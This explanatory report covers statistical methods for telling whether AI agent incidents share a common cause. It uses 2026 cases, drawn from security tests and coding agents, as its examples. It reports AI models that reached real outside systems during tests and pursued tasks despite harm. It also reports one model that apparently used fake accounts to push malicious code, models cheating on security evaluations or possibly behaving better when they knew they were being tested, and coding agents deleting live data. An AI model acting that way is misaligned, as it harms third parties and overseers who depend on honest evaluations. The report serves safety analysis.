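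They sorted each month in each record into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", based on how high the count was and whether it was rising. The two records agreed in 13 of the 85 months (15.3%), when chance would produce agreement in about eight (9.7%). Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, did not produce a statistically significant match.

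The database had no self-driving incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and those months automatically went into a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". California's record had no months in that phase, so these 46 months account for most of the 72 disagreements. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, whereas California had up to 22 collisions.

The records also cover different events. The database includes crashes of human-supervised Teslas and some incidents outside California. The mandatory reports include minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. The low kappa is good evidence that news reports can't replace the mandatory record, but it doesn't measure the share of collisions that the media missed.

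The database also missed changes that affected whole fleets. A statistical test for sudden shifts found five in California's record and three in the database, and only two matched by month. Abraham and colleagues think the missed shifts probably reflect changes in testing during the pandemic and the suspension of operations at Cruise. Anyone looking for common causes would especially want to find such events.

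Reading the database's reports closely worked better than analysing the counts. From the reports, Abraham and colleagues identified Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its departure in 2023. They had also analysed the California data, so this was not a blind test. Knowing when fleets grew or shrank helps explain changes in exposure, but it does not show whether cars failed together.

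### Estimating what is missing

Comparing two incomplete lists can give an estimate of how many incidents neither contains. This method, called capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. If two lists contain A and B incidents, and C incidents appear on both, the estimated total is

N ≈ A·B/C.

Wang and colleagues found 20 agent incidents in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, with six in both, so the formula gives a total of about 53. Together the databases contain 30 different incidents, so about 23 would be missing from both.

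The true number is probably much higher, because the formula assumes that appearing in one database makes an incident no more likely to appear in the other. Both databases draw on public sources, and a prominent story is likely to reach both. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents. Each of 100 prominent ones has a 50% chance of entering each database, and each of the other 900 has a 1% chance. Each database would have about 59 incidents, with about 25 in both, and the formula would estimate a total of only 139.

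Databases that copy from each other also overlap too much. Kumar and colleagues warn that duplicates from overlapping sources can't show how many events nobody disclosed. If one database covered mainly cyberattacks and the other mainly accidents, the overlap would be too small and the estimated total too high.

The method also depends on recognising the same incident on both lists. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) note in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that reports of similar accidents often lack the technical details needed to tell them apart. A better pair of lists for AI agents might be customers' complaints and automatic alerts from the provider's logs, since these do not depend on the same news coverage. Both would still miss an incident that looked like normal work in the logs and that the customer never noticed.

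An auditor can estimate the reporting rate, q, by finding the incidents in a random sample of task logs and checking them against customer reports. The sample must be large because incidents are rare. If each deployment does 100 tasks a day and fails on one day in 1,000, there is one failure per 100,000 tasks. A million tasks would contain about ten failures, too few to measure a 5% reporting rate. Forty million would contain about 400, and if customers had reported 20 of those, the 95% range for q would be about 3% to 8%.

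AI models could review that many tasks, but people would have to check what they flagged. Even a model that wrongly flagged only one harmless task in 10,000 would raise about 100 false alarms in a million tasks containing ten real incidents. An auditor can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from risky sessions, such as those with deletion commands, and then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. OpenAI's reviewers started with conversations in which the user's sentiment had worsened, which were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules. Without weighting, such a search would overrepresent incidents that upset users.

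Repeating the audit every month would show whether the reporting rate was changing. The auditor could also calculate F from the incidents in a random sample of constant size, because publicity doesn't affect which tasks enter the sample. But an audit can't cover customers whose logs the provider doesn't keep, and it misses harm that the logs don't show.

Drug researchers sometimes follow a smaller group of patients closely instead. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared voluntary reports of side effects per 10,000 daily doses sold with side effects per 10,000 doses used in a study that actively looked for them. An AI provider could compare complaints per 10,000 task-hours across all customers with incidents per 10,000 task-hours in a closely monitored group. If the rates were 0.2 and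 4, q would be 5%. The estimate would be wrong if the monitored customers used their agents more carefully than everyone else.

Mandatory reporting in one sector could serve as a benchmark for the others. If banks had to report every agent incident, an analyst could check how many of those incidents also appeared in voluntary databases. But the resulting q might not apply to software companies or hospitals. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that specialised sources tend to be more representative than databases built from the news but do not exist for every type of harm. Mandatory reports may also be incomplete, as Honda's were when they omitted 60% of the claims.

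When none of these methods gives a reliable q, an analyst can calculate bounds instead of a single estimate. Kumar and colleagues did this for records in which it was debatable whether the agent itself had acted. They classified the debatable cases first to minimize the share of records with real harm and then to maximize it, which gave bounds of 27% and 42%.

Suppose a year of incident reports on AI agents averages five reports a week and has an observed F of 1.6. The analyst knows only that customers report between 2% and 18% of incidents, and that this rate may vary by as much as 35% from week to week. Variation of that size could produce the whole excess over 1, so the true F could be as low as 1. If the rate was constant at 2%, the true F would be 31. For 10,000 deployments, ρ is therefore between 0 and 0.003.

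If audits showed that q was between 4% and 6% and varied by no more than 10%, the true F would be between about 10 and 16, and ρ between 0.0009 and 0.0015. Both ranges leave out chance variation in the weekly counts, which would widen them considerably if the record covered only one year.

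## How can a common cause be told from coincidence?

Independent incidents cluster more often than most people expect. Suppose AI agents cause an average of 60 independent incidents a year, or 1.15 a week. The probability of four or more in any particular week is only 3%, but the probability that at least one of the year's 52 weeks has four or more is 1 − 0.97⁵², or about 79%.

| Incidents within a week | In a week chosen in advance | In some calendar week of the year | In some seven-day period of the year |
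|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 3% | 79% | 97% |
| 5 or more | 0.7% | 29% | 66% |
| 6 or more | 0.1% | 6% | 23% |
| 7 or more | 0.02% | 1% | 5% |

The last column has the highest values because its seven-day periods can begin at any time and so include clusters that span two calendar weeks.

If an analyst notices four incidents between a Thursday and the following Wednesday, the relevant figure is the 97% chance that some seven-day stretch would contain four, not the 3% chance that this particular one would. Four incidents in any other seven days would have attracted the same attention. Searching for shared features afterwards makes it even easier to mistake coincidence for a common cause. If the analyst compares the four incidents on 20 unrelated features, such as the tool, the cloud region and the customer's industry, and each has a 5% chance of looking unusual by accident, there is a 64%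 chance that at least one will.

A cluster can still be a good reason to investigate. If the four incidents suggest that a certain tool is at fault, the analyst can write that hypothesis down and check it against the next three months of incidents or another provider's records. An ordinary test works on this new data because the hypothesis didn't come from it.

### Scan statistics and the Knox test

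When no new data is available, the analyst can correct for having searched the data for clusters. A scan statistic does this for clusters in time. The analyst slides a seven-day window across the record, notes the highest count, and calculates how often a record of independent incidents would have a maximum at least that high. With 60 incidents a year, the maximum has to reach about seven incidents before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

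The analyst usually gets the comparison from simulation, which can also allow for changes in exposure. If growing use raises the incident rate from 30 a year in January to 90 a year by December, the probability of five or more incidents in the last week of the year is about 3%, compared with 0.7% if use had been constant. Simulated incidents should follow the same growth, or the scan will keep finding clusters in December. If the analyst tries several window lengths, or scans each model version separately, every simulated record must go through the same search.

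Scanning only the dates of incidents misses what else they have in common. In 1964, George Knox proposed a test for childhood leukaemia that counts pairs of cases close together in both time and place. For AI agents, the test can use a shared model version or tool instead of closeness in place.

Suppose customers use ten model versions throughout a year, and each version has six of the 60 incidents. The incidents form 1,770 pairs, of which 150 share a version and, say, 34 occurred within three days of each other. If timing and version were unrelated, about 150 × 34/1,770, or 2.9 pairs, would share a version and occur within three days of each other. Ten such pairs would suggest that something was affecting one version at a time.

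To find out how unusual ten pairs are, the analyst shuffles the dates among the incidents thousands of times and counts the pairs each time. A standard formula for independent observations would be unreliable because pairs can share incidents. For example, five incidents on one version within three days make ten pairs by themselves.

The Knox test is useful for records without exposure data because a surge in use or publicity that affects every version equally does not produce a false result. The surge brings all incidents closer together in time, but the shuffled records keep it too. The test fails, however, if versions replace one another. If each of the ten versions were in use for only five weeks, incidents on the same version would automatically be close in time, and about 28 pairs would share a version and be close in time even if every failure were independent. In that case, the analyst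 could shuffle dates only among versions that were in use together, or group incidents by a longer-lived feature, such as the tool. Publicity about a single version would also produce a false result.

### Separate disclosures with a shared cause

Between July and September 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI models had reached real outside systems during security tests. The incidents show how a shared cause can look like a series of separate failures, and how hard those failures are to count. They don't show how often customers' agents fail, because the tests ran with some safeguards switched off.

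| Disclosed | Incidents | Who ran the test environment | Why the models could reach the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI: one, affecting Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data | OpenAI | A previously unknown software flaw |
| 30 July | Anthropic: three | Irregular | A connection that should have been closed |
| 4 August | UK AI Security Institute: one, with models from Anthropic and OpenAI | The institute | The institute allowed it |
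| 4 August | OpenAI: one | Irregular | A connection that should have been closed |
| 5 August | Meta: one | Irregular | A connection that should have been closed |
| 9 September | Anthropic: a fourth | Irregular | A connection that should have been closed |
| 18 September | Google: three | Irregular | A connection that should have been closed |

Irregular, a security firm that tests unreleased models for several AI developers, traced many of these incidents to one scenario that it had supplied to more than one customer. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers invented a company name for the scenario without realising that it matched a real domain. Because the internet connection was open, a few models targeted the real domain. Irregular argues that the disclosures after 30 July all concern this issue and are not materially separate incidents.

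Press coverage both overlooked a common cause and overstated one. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, counted companies, which made the Meta case look like a new failure. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026) attributed every incident disclosed by then to Irregular's environment. But OpenAI (2026) described its Irregular case and the UK institute's case as separate from the one at Hugging Face. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* sorted the disclosures by cause and also treated these cases as separate from the Hugging Face one.

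Entries in the OECD's incident monitor can mistakenly combine separate cases or repeat the same one. One entry, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), combines cases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The Meta case also appears to have two entries of its own, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) and *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026). An analyst who counted entries could therefore count the Meta case three times.

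Google's incidents took place in May and belong with the Irregular group, although Google confirmed them seven weeks after Anthropic's first disclosure. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that the scenario's fictional company shared its name with a real one, and that Irregular confirmed the same security issues were responsible. However, the Google tests reached three companies, and a shared name explains reaching one company more easily than it explains reaching three.

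Irregular's claim of a single scenario doesn't cover everything that happened in its environment either. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three different scenarios, only one of which involved the coincidence of names. Anthropic's fourth incident arose in yet another challenge. The number of separate failures therefore depends on the rule for deciding which ones are the same:

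| Rule for "same failure" | Largest group with a shared cause | Separate causes in total |
|---|---|---|
| Same test scenario | 6 of 11 incidents (55%) | 6 |
| Same supplier, and a connection that should have been closed | 9 of 11 (82%) | 3 |
| Any model reaching outside systems during a security test | 11 of 11 (100%) | 1 |

The first row accepts Irregular's account of the Meta and Google cases. The last rule is too broad to be useful because it groups incidents by outcome. Either of the other two rules could be right, depending on the purpose. Renaming the fictional company would have dealt with at most six incidents, while closing the connection would have dealt with nine.

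### How one disclosure led to the next

Five of the seven disclosures came within 16 days, but the incidents were spread over several months. The earliest known incident in Irregular's environment happened in January, and others followed from April onwards. A scan of disclosure dates would find a cluster in late July and early August, which mostly reflects when people started looking.

The reports that followed OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) are a clear case of stimulated reporting. Anthropic began searching its own records in response on 23 July and found its first three incidents the next day. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI about the related case on 29 July, and says it had notified all the affected developers by the end of the month.

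Without that search, the incidents might have remained unknown. When Anthropic published its findings, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Hugging Face, by contrast, had detected the activity on its own systems. The absence of reports from January to June is therefore weak evidence of how many incidents occurred in those months.

Anthropic's search also counted cases without an incident, which most incident records leave out. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to incidents, about one in 23,500. The search missed one set of runs, where Anthropic discovered the fourth incident in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records of model activity. Software picked out 9.2 million for an AI model to review, which found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. METR (2026), an organisation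 that evaluates AI models, made an initial scan of its own tests and found no evidence of such incidents.

The UK institute's case shows why counting actions is also misleading. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 test runs, between 25 and 28 July, and states that they were not separate incidents. The actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap that large in Mythos 5's direction only about 2% of the time. But they weren't independent, because some agents used what an earlier agent had left in public, which is a documented case of contagion on a small scale.

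### The environment, the models or both?

Irregular blames the environment. It says the real domain had weak security that most leading models could have overcome, so the incident reveals little about any one of them. Irregular was explaining its own mistake, but its view has some support because models from four developers were involved, and the connection should have been closed in every case.

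Anthropic at first took a similar view. On 30 July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. After six more weeks of analysis, it concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environment had been closed off as planned.

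These findings fit together if both causes were necessary. An open connection exposed many test runs to the same hazard, and the models' disposition affected how many of those runs went wrong. In the shock model of common-cause failures, the connection determines how many runs are exposed, and the disposition determines q, the probability that each exposed run fails. That probability was low even in the scenario with the unlucky name, where models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, so the environment can't be the whole explanation.

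Mythos 5 provides further evidence about disposition because it was involved in both one of the Irregular incidents and the UK institute's case. The institute ran its own environment and deliberately allowed internet access, so Irregular's mistake can't explain what happened there. An analyst who grouped incidents only by supplier would miss that the two cases share a model.

Other models share the weakness to some degree. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested for it in simulated versions of the institute's evaluation. The problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other developers showed similar results. In Anthropic's simulation of a comparable situation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful 82% of the time, and the seven other Claude models tested did so between 12% and 39% of the time. These rates are probably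 higher than in ordinary use, since the simulation software was set up to provoke misbehaviour.

In a separate analysis of cheating on security tests, UK AISI found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat. More capable models did not try consistently more or less often, which suggests that training methods matter a great deal. Developers that use similar methods could therefore produce models that share a weakness even though they share no code.

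What the incidents imply for ρ depends on which cause matters more. If the environment were the only cause, repairing it would remove the correlation, but if the models share a disposition, agents from different developers could also fail together in other environments where many of them meet the same kind of hazard.

### Coding agents that deleted data

The evidence for a common cause is weaker for destructive deletions by coding agents than for the security-test incidents, even though the deletions look more alike. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that the coding company Replit's agent had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. That month Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, reported losing files when Google's Gemini CLI tried to reorganise some folders. Similar reports continued into 2026.

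| Case | Model | Tool | Permissions | Source quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live database, July 2025 | Not named in Replit's public reply | Replit's agent | Could change the live database | User's posts, confirmed by Replit's chief executive |
| One user's files, July 2025 | A Gemini model | Gemini CLI | Could move files | User's published account |
| A company's live database, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | A coding agent | Could delete the database | Reports collected by the AI Incident Database |
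| Files of "a handful" of users, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's agent | Usually full access and no sandbox | Users' posts and a statement from OpenAI staff |
| 48,000 files, 2026 | A Claude model | Claude Code | Could delete files through links between folders | Trade press |

All the agents in the table had permission to delete or overwrite data, but this isn't evidence that permissive settings caused the failures to cluster. An agent without that permission could not have appeared in the table, and the table leaves out agents that had the same permission and deleted nothing.

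A shared model would not prove much either. If one version handled 40% of all coding work, there would be a 77% chance that at least two of six unrelated deletions involved it. It is also unremarkable that two cases occurred in July 2025. Even if an average of only six unrelated deletions a year reached the news, there would be a 68% chance of two or more falling in the same calendar month in a given year.

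The technical faults also differed. According to Gupta, the loss occurred because Gemini CLI proceeded as if it had created a folder when it had not. Claude Code mishandled Windows junctions, and GPT-5.6 went wrong when it redefined the variable for a user's home directory. Fixing any one of these faults would not have fixed the others.

All the agents may have had a more general tendency to delete or overwrite data without checking what would be lost. This is plausible, and the security-test incidents suggest that models from different developers can share a disposition. But a list of deletions can't test the idea, because almost any accidental deletion would fit it. The cases within the GPT-5.6 row do provide reasonable evidence of a shared weakness, because the users had the same model version and similar settings, and OpenAI identified the same faulty step. However, the public can't see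 the logs behind OpenAI's statement.

### Investigating root causes

The most direct test is to find out what went wrong in each incident. Investigators need a rule for "same failure" that is more specific than a shared outcome. One possible rule is that two incidents are the same failure if undoing one named change alone, such as a line of code, a setting or a release, would probably have prevented both. "Better safeguards" would not qualify because it could link any two incidents.

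Analysts should write down their rule for deciding which incidents share a cause before they sort the incidents. Ideally, two people would apply it separately, without seeing the dates, since knowing that two failures happened on the same afternoon makes a common cause seem more likely. The analysts can then test whether incidents assigned the same cause are close in time, which would be circular if the dates had influenced the sorting.

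A root-cause investigation can establish a link that no statistical test would find, such as a fictional company's name that matches a real domain. It can also separate two faults that happen to overlap. But it covers only incidents that someone noticed and for which logs survive, and investigators may stop at the first adequate explanation. On 30 July, Anthropic had an adequate explanation, which was that a connection had been left open when it should have been closed. A team with less time might have stopped there and never examined the models.

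The organisation investigating an incident often has a stake in the conclusion. Anthropic has therefore given METR access to its records and staff for an independent investigation. Outside reviewers can check whether the evidence supports the stated cause, but they still depend on what the company recorded.

### Staggered releases and rollbacks

A staggered release can show whether a new version causes failures before anyone knows how. Suppose a developer randomly assigns customers to five groups and updates one group each Monday. If the version is faulty, incidents should rise in each group the week it is updated. An outside event, such as a broken tool or a news story, would usually affect all five groups in the same week. If incidents rise in a different week for each group, unrelated causes would match the release order only once in 120 times.

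The groups have to be large enough for a rise in incidents to show. With 2,000 deployments in each group and a daily failure probability of 0.001 per deployment, a group has about 14 incidents a week. A version that doubles the risk would raise this to about 28, which would be hard to miss. But if customers report only 5% of incidents, the average would rise from 0.7 reports a week to 1.4, and that increase could not be detected from a single group's weekly count.

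Random assignment evens out differences between early and late adopters, and it also protects against a coincidence that affects many customers at once. If a cloud region fails on the day of a release, and the customers in the first group are all in that region, the new version will appear to be at fault. If the groups were chosen at random, the failure would affect all of them about equally.

Rollbacks offer a similar test in reverse, but they are easier to misread. Developers usually withdraw a version after a bad week, and the next week tends to be closer to average whatever they do. Suppose independent failures average ten a week, and the developer rolls back whenever there are 15 or more. The weeks that trigger a rollback have about 16 failures on average, and the weeks after them have ten. Incidents therefore fall by almost 40% on average even if the rollback has no effect.

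A developer could guard against this by first rolling back the version for a random half of customers. If failures fall by the same amount in both halves, the version was probably not responsible. A partial rollback is hard to justify if the failures are serious, because it leaves the other half exposed. A safer option is to run the withdrawn version in an isolated test environment and see whether the fault returns.

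Both methods identify a release, which may change the model, its instructions and its tools at the same time. Separate faults can also overlap, as three did in Claude Code in March and April 2026. Reverting the change behind one fault leaves the others active, so the improvement may be only partial and a correct diagnosis can look wrong. A staggered release cannot reveal a weakness that the old and new versions share, because every group has it before and after the update.

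### Customers who did not receive the change

When a developer updates most customers at once, some usually stay on the old version or reach the model by another route. Their reports can show what would have happened without the update. Suppose weekly reports rise from 10 to 40 among updated customers, and from 10 to 25 in an equally large group that did not update. Something affected both groups, perhaps a news story that prompted more reports. If it multiplied reports by 2.5 in each group, the updated customers would have filed 25 a week without the update, and the update accounts for the other 15.

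This calculation assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The analyst can check whether they did in earlier months, but a news story that names the new version will prompt more reports from its users than from anyone else. If the provider keeps logs for both groups, comparing damage in a random sample of those logs would avoid this problem.

The customers who avoided the update may also differ from those who received it. A bank that delays every update for a month probably restricts its agents in other ways too. A constant difference in failure rates does not bias the comparison, because the method compares changes within each group. But if the update's effect depends on the agents' settings, the result for one group will not apply to the other. For example, a fault that causes damage only when an agent has full access will look harmless among cautious customers.

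The change can also affect the group meant to be unaffected. If updated agents send bad output to agents on the old version, failures rise in both groups and the comparison understates the effect of the change. In the UK institute's tests, one GPT-5.6 Sol run used something another developer's agent had left behind, so even a different model was not an independent comparison.

### Replaying an incident on other models

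Replaying an incident with a different model can show whether that model would have failed in the same situation, which release data can't show. Gashi, Popov and Strigini (2007) used this approach on database software in *Fault Tolerance via Diversity for Off-the-Shelf Products*. They took bug reports from users of four database products and ran the input that had triggered each bug on the other products. Very few bugs caused a failure in a second product, and none caused failures in more than two. They concluded that running different products side by side would protect against most such faults.

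Anthropic did something similar with three of its incidents. It took the record of each one up to a point just before the harmful step, gave it to nine models and let each model choose the next step many times. The table shows roughly how often three of the models did not go ahead:

| Incident | Model originally involved | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model | Close to 0% | Close to 0% | 75% |
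| Opus 4.7 | 17% | Just under 50% | 82% |

Opus 5 always avoided the harmful step in one incident and hardly ever avoided it in another. A customer who switched from Mythos 5 to Opus 5 would have gained a great deal in the first incident, while one who switched from the internal model would have gained almost nothing in the second. An average over all incidents would hide this difference. All the models came from one developer, so the results don't show how much protection another company's model would provide.

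Anthropic also changed one detail of an incident at a time, which can help to identify its cause. In replays of the original Opus 4.7 incident, the model went on to interact with the real system about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the system belonged to a real company barely changed this (67%). A notice on the system that it was off limits reduced the figure to 23%, and a clear instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. The missing limits on what the model could do were therefore an important part of the cause, and other tests that omit them might produce the same failure.

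Replays of AI agents are less conclusive than replays of database bugs because an agent may act differently each time. If a model makes a certain mistake in 20% of attempts, five replays have a 33% chance of not showing it. Replaying incidents from only one model also tends to bias the comparison in favor of other models, because that model failed in every one of those incidents. Gashi, Popov and Strigini avoided this by collecting bug reports for all four database products.

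Anthropic also points out that in most of its replays, a model took a single step after a long series of steps chosen by another model, and it might never have reached that point on its own. Running the whole task from the beginning avoids this problem, but the model may then realise that the situation is simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about why newer models behaved better in such tests. Their training may have improved, or they may have known they were being evaluated.

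A replay measures how strongly two models' failures are associated when both face the same situation, which corresponds to φ in the formula ρ = s·φ. It can reveal a weakness that every version shares, which a staggered release can't. But like any laboratory test, it can't measure s, which depends on the work customers give their agents.
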